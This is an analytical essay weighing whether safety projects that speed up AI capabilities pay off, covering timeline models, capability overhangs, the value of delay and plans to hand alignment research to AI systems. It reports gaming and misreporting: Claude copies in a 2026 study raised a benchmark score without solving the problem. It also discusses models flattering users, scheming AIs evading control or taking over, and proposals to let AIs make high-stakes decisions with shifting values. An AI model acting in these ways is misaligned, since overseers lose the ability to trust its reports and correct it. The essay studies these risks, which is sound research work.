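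A one-off jump in capability worth a month of progress brings AGI forward by a month, as long as the current level of capability determines the pace. The jump puts the field where it would have been a month later, and the field follows the same path from there. This is true even under hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as AI improves, though one commenter thought the loss might be larger in that case. To bring AGI forward by more than a month, a project has to change something that a month of ordinary progress would not have changed.

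- It could raise the growth rate permanently. If dangerous AI is five doublings away, a lasting 2% speed-up brings it forward by 36 days. If it is ten doublings away, the figure is 72 days.
- Other people's progress could slow down later for an outside reason, such as a legal limit on computing power. If growth fell from 100% a year to 10%, the 5.9% jump would be worth about seven months. But if growth rose to tenfold a year because of better hardware, the jump would be worth only nine days.
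- It could change the direction of the field. Conjecture argues that AI research might have taken a quite different and safer path if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn attention to scaling. On that view, there was no fixed path for those models to move the field along.

The funder's six-day estimate already includes three days for extra investment and faster research, assuming both effects last 180 days. If there is reason to think they would be permanent, the estimate is too low.

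One-off jumps and lasting speed-ups reduce the time available at different stages of AI development. After a jump, AI reaches every later stage sooner but passes through it at the usual pace, so people lose time with today's models. A lasting speed-up of 2% shortens every stage, including the final year before dangerous AI, which becomes about a week shorter.

### Research that cannot be hurried

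In 2022, Nate Soares gave another reason to value time highly. In his simplified model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks that each need 25 years of serial time, meaning calendar time needed because the steps must be done in order. Four people could work on these chunks at once, but a fifth wouldn't help, so the whole job takes at least 25 years.

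If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. A project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24, one too few, and humanity fails even if the project completes all 900 years of the parallel work. Soares thinks people who boast of two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities are usually speeding up the parallel work while losing time, which is the bottleneck.

He expected long chunks of serial work because of how theoretical subjects have developed. Researchers often build a field on slightly wrong concepts, and it takes a new generation, trained in those concepts but not attached to them, to find better ones. If alignment needs several such rounds, many brilliant people arriving in the last five years won't be enough. He thought 25 years was, if anything, optimistic. He looked more favourably on theoretical work that might advance capabilities, because he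 thought it advanced the serial part. Most oversight research studies how current systems behave, and that work can be done in parallel.

A commenter on Conjecture's post replied that Soares had given no real evidence that alignment is so serial. That is a fair criticism of the numbers, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence and we can't count the steps it takes. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity to the finished theory, which was one of the hardest problems in physics. Capabilities research may have serial parts too. If AGI has to wait for new power stations, an algorithm that arrives six days early may not bring it any closer.

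In the model, acceleration also does less expected harm when AGI's arrival date is unknown. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive on any day of the next 50 years. A project that brings it forward by two years does harm only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between years 25 and 27, just after the serial work was finished. The chance of that is 4%, compared with about 0.03% for a project that brings AGI forward by six days.

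The funder can compare this loss with the benefit. The serial work has a 50% chance of being ready in time. If the oversight tool raises the chance that the parallel work is also ready by 1 percentage point, it adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success, about 15 times the loss from the six days. Soares would dispute the 1 percentage point. He thinks the parallel work isn't the bottleneck, and if it will be ready anyway, the tool adds nothing to justify losing even six days. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the tool's kind of safety work is in short supply, which a funder can investigate without first settling how long alignment takes.

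### Multiplying three guesses

Another comment on Conjecture's post, which readers usually credit to Christiano, asks for numbers and offers a model with three guesses.

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. The comment puts it at 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
- B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities as a side effect, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
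- C is how bad it is to bring AI forward by a month, compared with how good it is to bring safety research forward by a month. The guess is 10.

The harm from the side effects, as a share of the value of the safety work, is A × B × C. For example, suppose 1,000 of 100,000 AI researchers work on safety, and in a month they produce a month of safety progress. If they worked on capabilities instead, they would add about 1% to the field's effort and bring AI forward by 0.3 days. Their safety work has a tenth of that effect, so it brings AI forward by 0.03 days. If each day AI is brought forward does ten times as much harm as a day of safety progress does good, the harm cancels 0.3 days of safety progress, which is 1% of the month's work.

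Much of the disagreement is about B. According to the comment, many people in AI safety put B at around 100%, and sometimes at 1,000% for good alignment work.

| B | Cost if A is 1% | Cost if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% of the safety work's value | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

Side effects matter little in the top row, but in the bottom row safety research at best breaks even and at worst does ten times as much harm as good.

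The comment's author leans towards the estimate in the top row or a lower one, because capabilities research is perhaps less than 30% of what brings AGI closer. The rest includes faster chips, a growing workforce and experience with products. That reduces the loss to about 1%. Avoiding the side effects could cause a much larger loss. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the remaining ones, and the author guesses this would be at least twice as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%.

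Christiano's guess that he alone brought powerful AI forward by a few days between 2017 and 2020 points to a value of B above 100%, absurd as it sounds that safety researchers would advance capabilities more than people who are trying to. With A at 1% and B at 10%, all safety researchers together would have brought powerful AI forward by only a day and a half over those four years. Part of the difference arises because his guess includes some early work on language models and the whole field was smaller then. Still, the difference suggests that a handful of projects produce most of the side effects. An average value of B may therefore be badly wrong for a particular tool, even if it is fine for judging safety research as a whole.

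The funder can skip A and B by using the project's own estimate. C is the same exchange rate as c in the net effect, if one measures both safety and capability in months of progress. With C at 10, the tool's six days of acceleration cancel 60 days of work by the entire safety field. A tool that made all safety research 10% more productive would take 600 days to make up for that loss. Most single projects would fail such a demanding standard, but most also bring AI forward by much less than six days.

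The guess of 10 for C assumes that safety research is a tenth of everything that reduces the risk from AI, so losing a month of all of it is ten times as bad as losing a month of safety research. The other nine tenths include governments, companies and the public learning to deal with AI. According to the comment, C would rise as the world responded more, and it probably has. Since 2023, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and OpenAI has shelved a model that fell short on safety. If safety research hasn't grown as fast as these other responses, C is now above 10. If C were 50, the tool's six days would cancel 300 days of the field's work.

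### Whether lost time comes back

Christiano worried that holding back RLHF would create a capability overhang, so that people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would then be faster and more abrupt. On this view, closing an overhang early would slow later progress, which would recover some of the time lost.

A further comment on Conjecture's post, also usually credited to him, puts numbers on this. Suppose research makes AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would today. AGI might then arrive only half a year sooner, because chips, data centres and trained engineers take time to arrive however good the models look. The world has lost one year now and regained half a year later. Later years are worth more, since safety researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and more people take the risk seriously. If a later year is worth two of today's, the trade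 breaks even:

net gain = time regained × value of later time − time lost = 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

If later years are worth three times as much as today's, the world gains the equivalent of half a year. If they are worth twice as much but the world regains only a quarter of a year, it loses the equivalent of half a year.

The comment uses this to argue only that acceleration is less bad than it looks. Its author thought the world would probably have been better off with GPT-3 in 2010, because people would have had longer to prepare, but that faster progress had become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3's actual release. Conjecture agreed but put the turning point nearer GPT-2. So by 2023 both sides thought faster progress was probably harmful, but they disagreed about how harmful it was and how much evidence anyone should need before risking it.

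Another commenter described when closing an overhang would be clearly good. Imagine that AGI is exactly ten years away, and that pressing a button delivers five years of progress today, followed by five years with none. AGI arrives on the original date, but researchers have had five extra years with much better models. The benefit depends on two assumptions: somebody was certain to close the overhang eventually, and closing it early leads to no new investment or discoveries. No real project guarantees a pause in progress afterward, and a better product usually attracts new investment and leads to new discoveries.

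There may also be no later period in which to recover the lost time. If closing an overhang is the only step left before AGI, research that closes it produces AGI. Even if dangerous AI is two years away, shortages of chips and people may not slow progress much before then.

There is little evidence that fast progress now causes slow progress later. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, described an unpublished look at past advances in AI and other technologies. Large advances appeared to have no effect on the later rate of progress in percentage terms. The data were few and the analysis was rough, but if the pattern holds, slower progress later will not make up for a year lost now. The pattern also counts against Conjecture's idea that early gains make later progress faster.

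Conjecture and a critic also disagreed about chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture had heard that people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used language models, knew about the technique years before it became widespread. It thought this delay had greatly slowed progress, which would make keeping quiet about capabilities very valuable. The critic answered that the technique spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, that researchers at the big labs had often discussed it, and that the delay made almost no difference. The critic also asked what significant gain had come from training models to reason this way.

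Reasoning models have since become one of the largest advances of the period, so Conjecture was right that the technique could add a great deal of capability. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, well after the technique was public. Most of the delay came from the need for capable models and a lot of engineering, not from secrecy. This partly supports the overhang argument, since publishing the technique a year earlier might have brought reasoning models forward by much less than a year.

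For the oversight tool, the funder should ask what would limit progress after its release. If competitors would be short of chips or engineers, the shortage will slow them and restore some of the lost time. If they have plenty of both and lack only a better training signal, they will slow very little, and most of the lost time will stay lost.

### What a year of delay is worth

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, weighs the harm of delay against its benefits in a 2026 essay on deliberately restraining AI development. During a delay, people keep dying and other catastrophes remain possible. About 0.75% of people die each year, and for existential catastrophes that don't involve AI, such as an engineered pandemic, he uses a rate of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, he argues, a year of delay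 is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes a slightly different approach and compares the sizes of the risks. It argues that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of other existential risks. Carlsmith's version is better for valuing the time lost, because it depends on how *fast* the risk falls. Under his version, a 5% risk that falls by 1 percentage point a year gives a reason to wait, but a 50% risk that never falls does not.

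The same distinction applies to a question in Conjecture's comments about why anyone should avoid AGI if the world has an 11% chance of catastrophe without it. An 11% chance spread over a century is about 0.12% a year, so waiting would be justified even if it reduced AI risk only slightly each year. If the 11% refers to the next ten years, the rate is about 1.2% a year, and delay is much harder to justify.

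The table subtracts the yearly loss from waiting from the yearly fall in AI risk, then scales the result to the tool's six days. All figures are in percentage points.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Value of a year's delay for humanity's future | Value for a person alive today | Cost of losing six days, for humanity's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.70 | None (a slight gain) |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.007 |
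| 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 4.90 | 4.25 | 0.081 |

If AI risk falls by 1 percentage point for each year of delay, the tool has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.015 points to justify bringing AGI six days closer. If the risk falls by only half a point a year, whether losing six days is harmful overall depends on whose interests count. Bostrom argued in 2026 that people alive today should want a pause of a few years at most, because most of them will die if they wait long for the medicine that superintelligence could provide. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations and so favours longer delays.

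He also rejects very strict standards for continuing AI development, such as a formal proof of safety, because the other risks continue in the meantime. The same reasoning counts against Conjecture's demand for an overwhelming case. A standard of proof should depend on how likely people are to fool themselves and how much harm each mistake would do. Neither is extreme enough here to automatically rule out a project with a large expected benefit.

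Carlsmith's essay also points to a harm that a count of days leaves out. A developer ahead of its rivals can use its lead to slow down and work on safety, so a technique that helps the rivals catch up reduces the time it has to do so.

Something similar applies to an international pause that limits computing power. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, somebody who ignored the pause and had a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, or about four and a half years with a hundredth. Publishing a technique that makes training 1.5 times as efficient would shorten either period by nearly five months. Others might eventually find the technique, but fewer people would be looking during a pause. For a funder who thinks a pause is likely, publishing the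 method behind the oversight tool is therefore more dangerous than the six-day estimate suggests.

### Forecasts that differ by decades

Forecasts made in late 2026 for when AI will outdo people at most work range from the next year or two to around the middle of the century. Changing the forecast changes every estimate above of how much the lost time matters, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

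In Soares's model, losing six days matters most when the serial work will only just be finished in time. If AGI is two years away, the research will be 23 years short, and losing six days makes no practical difference. Only a very long halt would help in that case, and Soares and Yudkowsky argue for one, during which people would make human researchers more intelligent. If AGI is 40 years away, there are 15 years to spare, so losing six days again makes almost no difference.

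In the other models, losing time matters more as AGI approaches, because safety research becomes more useful, governments and companies respond more, and the loss is less likely to be made up. Someone who expects AGI soon should therefore expect each extra month to reduce AI risk by more, as long as people use it well.

AI systems that do research could make serial time, in Soares's sense, much less of an obstacle. If they think about 12 times as fast as people and don't have to wait for slow experiments or human checks, twenty-five years of thinking might fit into two. But each calendar day would also contain more research. Carlsmith stresses that time matters even if AI systems do nearly all the alignment work. If they work ten times as fast as today's researchers in the final month, losing six days of that month loses two months of research at today's pace. A project that permanently speeds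 up AI shortens that final month, while one that gives a single early jump does not.

A funder who is unsure when AGI will arrive should estimate how much the lost time raises AI risk under each forecast, then average the estimates, weighted by probability. Suppose the funder gives a 20% chance to AGI within a couple of years, with each year of delay lowering the risk by 5 percentage points, and an 80% chance to AGI decades away, with each year of delay lowering it by half a point. Losing the six days then raises AI risk by 0.2 × 0.081 + 0.8 × 0.007, or about 0.02 percentage points, and three quarters of that comes from the forecast the funder thinks is less likely. So even a funder who expects AGI in the 2050s should base the estimate mainly on how much a week of delay would lower the risk if AGI came in 2028.

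## Applying the test to AI that does alignment research

The oversight tool made AI more capable as a side effect. Some safety researchers now want to make AI more capable on purpose, in the skills that alignment research needs. They expect AI systems to do most safety research before long, and they want those systems to be good at it while still weak enough to be fairly safe. The capability gain is then also the protective gain, so the funder can no longer count the two separately.

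The skill these researchers mention most is conceptual reasoning. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* defines this as reasoning about questions where nobody has access to the right answer and there is no practical, agreed method for finding it. Philosophy is the standard example. Evaluating an argument for the safety of a new kind of AI is often another.

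It isn't obvious why anyone concerned about safety would want to improve AI reasoning. The blogger weyxie points out in *define measure and improve reasoning qualities* that reasoning helps researchers align AI and would also help a misaligned AI take control. weyxie wants better reasoning but doesn't explain why it would favour safety. The usual explanation depends on a plan for handoff, which means letting AI systems do nearly all further safety research and make the related decisions.

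### Handing off early

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out the plan in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* They mainly consider a developer that has to move quickly to keep up with its rivals. At first the developer can rely on control, meaning checks and limits that would prevent a catastrophe even if an AI were trying to cause one. Greenblatt and Stastny expect control to stop working once AI systems are capable enough, and human checking to become too slow for such a developer.

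After handoff, the AIs would build and align their successors, deal with outside dangers such as a reckless competitor, and decide what to work on first. People would still settle long-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth, and the AIs would have to remain open to correction. Greenblatt and Stastny think handing off in a hurry is very risky and would much rather have more time.

They want to hand off the work to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker systems are easier to oversee on any given task, would find it harder to take over, and are less likely to be scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals while seeming to cooperate). The developer may not need smarter AIs, because AIs only as smart as the best human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast.

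The first AIs needn't be perfect, as long as they are trustworthy and sensible enough to make their successors more so. Each generation can then improve on the last. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this can happen, but they don't know how good the first systems have to be. They think that if the AIs get a good start, the chance that they manage the risks is perhaps more than 90%, even with a lead over rivals of only about a month.

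The lead matters because keeping AIs trustworthy takes work that a less careful rival can skip. Suppose reaching some level of capability takes four months of work, and keeping the systems trustworthy up to that level takes another two. A rival that starts a month later but skips the extra work gets there a month before the careful developer. The careful developer needs a lead of at least two months, unless its AIs can gain time in another way, such as persuading the rival to slow down.

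One defender of the plan gives rough figures for how much faster the research would have to go. Suppose a rival is three months from a dangerous breakthrough, and people would need 25 to 125 years of research to deal with it safely. The work would then have to go 100 to 500 times faster. AIs that think 50 times as fast as people could manage that if there were enough of them to give another factor of ten. The defender guesses that the speed-up might be only tenfold if people checked the work as it went along, even with help from methods like debate. But the defender also admits that the work might need to go only ten times faster, rather than 500, and that scalable oversight might then be enough. In that case, the funder's oversight tool would be more useful than a plan for doing without oversight.

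### Getting the right skills first

AIs that take over safety research need to be good at more than AI engineering. Greenblatt and Stastny also want them to be good at messy conceptual work, anticipating safety problems, and making strategic decisions when feedback is poor or never comes. Companies have less reason to train these skills, since customers can't easily tell which model gives better advice about a decision whose results take ten years to appear.

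To use invented figures, suppose handoff requires a conceptual skill of 10, and conceptual skill normally lags 4 points behind general ability. A project that cuts the lag to 1 point lets a developer hand off to a much weaker system, with a general ability of 11 instead of 14.

| | General ability at handoff | Conceptual skill at handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Without the project | 14 | 10 |
| With it, if the developer stops as soon as it can | 11 | 10 |
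| With it, if the developer trains until the same date as before | 14 | 13 |

The second row gives the argument for the project. The AIs can do the necessary research, and because they are weaker in general, they are easier to test and less likely to be scheming. In the third row, the developer uses the gain to hand off to a more skilful system that is no weaker in general than before. The AIs may do better research, but if they are misaligned, the extra skill makes them more dangerous. If the developer never hands off, its safety research is limited by how fast people can check the work, so better conceptual skill helps less and the danger remains. The funder therefore has to ask about the developer's plans, as with any other safety gain that a developer could use up.

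Wei Dai has proposed making AI competent at strategy, a related skill, so that it can help people arrange a pause in AI development instead of rushing to solve alignment. He acknowledges that this only works if the AIs are already aligned, and that strategic skill could make things worse if they are not.

A critic of such plans, writing on LessWrong in 2026, doubts that strategic skill would favour a pause even if the AIs were aligned, because the companies will have the most computing power and the best models, and so can make better use of AI lobbyists than the people lobbying against them. A researcher who has worked on a decision-theory dataset replied that the skill to improve is *judging* whether a pause is needed, which helps whichever side is right. This reply works if leaders act on what their AIs tell them, but a company that has already made up its mind can still use its AIs to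 argue for its decision.

### Scoring arguments when nobody knows the answer

It is hard to improve a skill without measuring it. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests that either avoid asking for the right answer to a disputed question or ask for a right answer only where experts agree there is one.

- The largest contains 560 short texts that take a position on a topic such as philosophy or AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each argument, and the model has to rate it too. As Epoch AI explains, the score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings.
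- Another test checks whether a model contradicts itself. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that a treaty will be signed, for example, it can't also think there is a 40% chance that the treaty will be signed and obeyed. The index uses 567 checks of this kind, which the team went through by hand.
- The last has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve accurate predictions of the model's own behaviour, or dealings with near copies of it.

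The argument ratings count for 60% of the index and the other tests for 20% each. A score of 0 means random guessing. Because experts disagree somewhat, the team thinks even a perfect judge of arguments would score only about 85 on the first test, which puts the ceiling for the whole index at about 91:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Models get nearly all the multiple-choice questions right (98% for Claude Fable 5), so most of the remaining gap is in judging arguments and staying consistent.

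The results give mixed evidence on whether anyone can improve this skill separately from other capabilities. Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other benchmarks but not on this index, which suggests that the skill is partly separate. But the scores of each company's most capable model have risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, so the skill also improves through ordinary development. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that scores on the argument test will start to approach the ceiling in about a year. If so, a project that takes two years to improve models' judgement of arguments may deliver what companies already have. As with any other safety benchmark, a funder would want to see how strongly scores correlate with general capability.

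The index also depends heavily on a few people. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments. Others rated some of them independently, including about 50 that four to six people rated and then discussed for seven or eight hours in total. The experts agreed with one another much more than models agree with them. This is good evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary, but experts who talk to each other a lot can share a mistake. A model could also raise its score by learning what this group finds convincing, which would do little to improve its judgement on questions the group has got wrong. So far the index tests only whether models can judge arguments, but AIs doing alignment research will also have to come up with them.

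### What AI researchers have achieved

AI has done much better at alignment research whose results can be scored. In 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude work on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The copies recovered 97% after about 800 hours of combined work.

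That is an impressive result on the chosen problem. The best method also worked on new mathematics problems, but less well on coding. It made no clear difference when the team tried it on a larger model in Anthropic's own training system. Some of the copies found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and people had to catch them. As with any figure for performance gap recovered, 97% doesn't show that anyone understood the strong model better.

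In another Anthropic study from 2026, Claude improved scores on ten categories of alignment failure without any loss of capability. Research like that has a close to ideal ratio of safety to capability. It also weakens the assumption that AI can do useful alignment research only after somebody has improved its philosophy. But a developer still needs to know whether better scores mean a model will behave well in situations the tests don't cover.

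Both results fit a pattern from METR's early 2026 report on AI risk, quoted by Cooper and colleagues. AI agents had much worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong on problems that allowed many attempts and easy checks on progress. Weak-to-strong training suited them because every attempt produced a number. Choosing that problem, and deciding whether the number measures what people hope it does, takes conceptual reasoning. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith worries about research that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily check, since alignment may need a lot of it.

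AIs that do alignment research can cause harm through poor work, even if they aren't scheming. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* discusses John Wentworth's argument that the most likely cause of disaster is AI slop, meaning research that looks good but is wrong. A developer might accept a flawed solution to alignment because its own AIs recommended it and nobody had time to find the flaw. If that is the main danger, improving AIs' judgement would itself reduce the risk.

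### Whether the skills can be separated

*Anti-Slop Interventions?* concludes that capabilities research and alignment research have converging interests, since both would benefit if AI stopped producing slop. The LessWrong critic sees the same overlap as a reason to avoid this work. Current models are bad at alignment research because they judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy concepts and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. These weaknesses also make them bad at AI research in general, so fixing them would speed up capabilities research as well as alignment research.

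The critic also sees a tension in the defence. Supporters say that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because companies neglect it, and that improving it has little effect on capabilities because companies have already made the easy gains there. If the two skills overlap, it is hard to see how both claims could be true.

The dataset researcher thinks models can be made better at philosophy without becoming more capable in other areas, because the neglected skills are specific to philosophy. A speaker of Ainu, a rare language from Japan, could probably make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them better at debating it in other languages. Similarly, teaching a model about moral philosophy or decision theory needn't make it better at designing chips. The researcher saw models make absurd statements while working on decision theory, such as that 0 is greater than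 1, though they made no such mistakes in mathematics. They seemed to lose a skill they already had when the subject changed, so restoring it in decision theory would not improve their work in other subjects.

An example with invented numbers shows how small the overlap must be for the defence to hold. Suppose each doubling of the effort spent on a skill improves it by the same amount, and that companies have spent 1,000 units of effort on AI engineering, while everyone together has spent 10 on philosophy. One more unit gives philosophy about 0.14 of a doubling, but would give engineering only 0.0014, so the two claims are compatible. But if a tenth of the gain in philosophy carries over to engineering, engineering gains 0.014, ten times what it would gain if the unit were spent on it directly. The project does less for engineering than an engineering project of the same size only if the carry-over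 is below about 1%.

That comparison makes the project look worse than it is, since engineering still gains only a tenth as much as philosophy. The funder can weigh that tenth against c as usual. But the comparison does show that the argument "companies already push this so hard that we can add nothing" applies only to work on the skills that companies push. Outsiders who work on a neglected skill have a large effect on it and on any other skills to which the gains carry over.

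The evidence on carry-over is mixed. The critic notes that training models on logic problems improved their scores on unrelated mathematics tests. People who work on capabilities have told the dataset researcher that training on one type of task usually doesn't carry over very far at smaller scales. They also consider philosophy too distant from what customers want to help much. Both sides agree there are exceptions, such as getting models to reason at length.

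The researcher also doubts that philosophy would make AI more inventive at engineering. In mathematics and programming, a company can generate a huge number of attempts, check them automatically and reward the one in a billion that contains a clever idea. In philosophy, nobody could reliably tell that attempt from the confused ones, so a model would be more likely to learn to impress its graders. This argument implies that the training companies already do is the best way to get creative AI engineers. That seems right for problems whose answers can be checked automatically, but it is less convincing for choosing a research direction, which AI engineering also requires and which companies can't check automatically either.

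### Techniques spread more easily than datasets

A method for improving a narrow skill may also improve other skills. The critic's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which looked harmless but led to reasoning models. A technique that gets better philosophy from AI might also get better AI research from it, once a company noticed that it worked.

The dataset researcher mostly agrees, and so advises against looking for general techniques. Other researchers would probably find them anyway, which makes the work redundant as well as risky. It is better to do work specific to philosophy, such as recording philosophers' discussions for models to learn from, writing test questions, or adapting an existing method until it works on philosophical arguments. Some techniques may also help philosophy more than other fields. Companies train on automatic checks wherever they can, so learning from an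 AI grader's opinion is most useful in fields without such checks, such as philosophy.

If outsiders publish a benchmark, a reckless company can also use it to improve its own models' judgement about what to research, which shrinks a careful company's lead. Redwood Research asks people to request access to its collection of rated arguments instead of publishing it. That limits the problem but makes it harder for outsiders to check the ratings. The critic wants people doing this kind of research to invite criticism and to decide in advance what they will do with a dangerous finding, which seems reasonable whatever the balance turns out to be.

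### Who loses when AI arrives sooner

AI that is better at safety research doesn't help some of the people trying to reduce the risk. The critic doubts that AI from six months in the future would make it much easier for safety advocates in the US Congress to pass a bill, while companies would find that AI very helpful. People campaigning for a pause, or building ways to verify a treaty on computing power, mostly lose time.

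In reply, one commenter pointed out that the number of days left is a poor measure of how much safety research will get done. If AI does the research, making it better at research increases the amount done before dangerous AI arrives, even if there are fewer days. Suppose that in the last 100 days before dangerous AI arrives, AI systems will do ten times as much safety research each day as people do now, or 1,000 days' worth at today's rate. A project that makes them 5% more productive adds 50 days' worth. If the project also brings dangerous AI forward by two days, and each lost day removes ten days' worth of research, it loses 20 days' worth, for a net gain of 30.

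The exchange rate of ten is Christiano's old guess for how bad lost time is, including the time that governments and the public lose. At a rate of 50, the loss is 100 and the project does harm. So the critic and the commenter could agree about everything the AIs will do and still disagree about the project, because one of them expects Congress to do more with the time.

Making AIs more skilled at safety research may also be the wrong priority. To hand that research over, people need AIs that are both good at it and trustworthy. The critic thinks skill will probably come with general capability, while trustworthiness will be harder to get, since companies still can't reliably stop models from flattering users or departing from the principles written for them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AIs will be skilled enough and, independently, a 40% chance that they will be trustworthy enough.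 The chance of both is 32%. Raising the chance of enough skill by ten percentage points increases this to 36%, while raising the chance of enough trustworthiness by the same amount increases it to 40%.

The dataset researcher answers that models are already trustworthy enough for more skill to help. Claude Opus 5.5 is much more useful for alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was, mostly because of ordinary capabilities work. Some alignment fixes, such as making an AI grader harder to fool, also look a lot like that work. This is a good answer for research that people still supervise. It is weaker for handoff, because occasional flattery of users, which is only a nuisance when someone checks the model's work, could be a disaster without that check.

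The critic isn't confident that such projects do harm on balance, and argues only that they are an unnecessary risk when other work looks equally promising. The dataset researcher finds this unconvincing as it stands, because every alternative has side effects too. Experiments on alignment training, for instance, teach companies how training works in general. Choosing between projects requires estimating and comparing their benefits and side effects, and neither side has done so with numbers.

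### A weakness that may be protecting people

Most of this dispute concerns how much sooner AI will arrive. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) raises the more worrying objection that poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps current AIs safe. In this view, today's models are already somewhat misaligned, but they reason too poorly to turn scattered bad tendencies into a consistent aim, so they don't scheme. If researchers removed this weakness, dangerous systems would arrive earlier and at a lower level of general ability.

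In the invented example, the project let a developer hand off alignment research to a system with a general ability of 11 instead of 14, assuming the weaker system was less likely to be scheming. But if scheming depends mostly on conceptual skill, which is 10 in both cases, the developer gains much less safety than it thinks.

The people williawa is answering had already called this problem "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but they expected conceptual reasoning to help safety research more than it helps scheming. Supporters also argue that scheming needs other abilities, which the project wouldn't improve. And if conceptual skill is going to arrive anyway, people may prefer to see its effects in systems that are still easy to catch scheming.

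The dataset researcher shares part of the concern, and considers it more serious than any effect on general capabilities. Companies put so much effort into general capabilities that outsiders hardly matter, but nobody is deliberately training models in skills that would mainly help them take over, so an outsider who improved such a skill by accident could make a big difference. This position is consistent, but it means that the main argument for ignoring side effects, that outsiders add little to what companies already do, doesn't apply to the most dangerous one.

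Neither side has much evidence here. A funder could gather some fairly cheaply by paying a team to train one copy of a small model on philosophical arguments and another on the same amount of ordinary text, then compare the two on existing tests for deception. A clear difference would support williawa's view. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against it, since a small model may be unable to scheme whatever it reads.

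### If AI does the understanding

Under handoff, AIs take over alignment research and human understanding no longer has to keep pace with them. The AIs do work that nobody has time to check, so the gap between AI ability and human understanding grows quickly. If AI ability rises by 12 after handoff and human understanding rises by 1, the gap grows by 11. Handoff therefore fails any version of the test that counts only what people understand.

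A defender can answer that people wanted to understand AI so that somebody would notice and correct its mistakes, and that a trustworthy AI can do both. Airline passengers are safe because engineers understand jet engines, even though few passengers do. If the AIs' own understanding of their successors rises by 11, and they use it on people's behalf, the gap that matters grows by only 1. The defender can also argue that if a rival is about to build something dangerous, a developer that insists on understanding every step could keep its own systems safe and still fail to prevent the catastrophe.

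But passengers have good reasons to rely on engineers. Independent inspectors check the engines, and decades of records show how often engines fail. The first AIs to take over safety research would have no such record in that role, and the inspectors best able to check their work would be other AIs, perhaps copies with the same faults. The test is whether people know enough about a system to rely on it. A defender who counts the system's own understanding because the system is trustworthy has assumed what the test is supposed to establish.

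Greenblatt and Stastny mostly set this problem aside by assuming that other work has dealt with scheming and anything else that would make tests of a model's behaviour misleading. That is a sensible way to study the rest of the plan, but their estimate of a more than 90% chance of success applies only after a good start, which people would have to establish for themselves. If the chance of a good start is 50%, the chance of success is about 45%.

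Handoff still requires people to understand one system well, but they no longer need to follow every later generation. Under this plan, that system has roughly human ability, which is the best argument for handing off to the weakest system that can do the job. Before handoff, a developer could test that system by giving it old research questions that took experts years to settle, provided the answers were not in its training data, or by letting it make plans for a week at a time and checking how they turned out. A developer in a hurry may not have time for such tests.

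They also don't work for every question the AIs will face. Carlsmith suggests that philosophy, especially ethics, may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research, and that good philosophy may depend partly on how humans in particular think rather than on objectively correct answers. If he is right, an AI could reason without error and still reach conclusions that people would reject after careful thought, and a record of successful predictions wouldn't reveal this.

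Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published an argument for going much further and handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and sometimes change their values as a result. One reason it gives for preferring this to human control is that AIs are likely to be wiser and more virtuous than people. Greenblatt and Stastny want AIs to stay open to correction and to leave long-term decisions to people, so an early mistake is at least partly reversible. Under the Forethought proposal, an AI whose values have changed may be working as intended, so people would need to tell moral progress from a fault. That takes more understanding than checking whether an AI still does what they ask.

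Greenblatt and Stastny allow for a partial handoff, in which a developer gives AIs some tasks while people keep others, such as strategic decisions, until people become too slow to compete. During that period, the developer could have people and AIs answer the same questions separately and record every disagreement. When it later becomes clear who was right, the developer learns how far to trust the AIs on similar questions.

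## Reaching a decision: one project worked through

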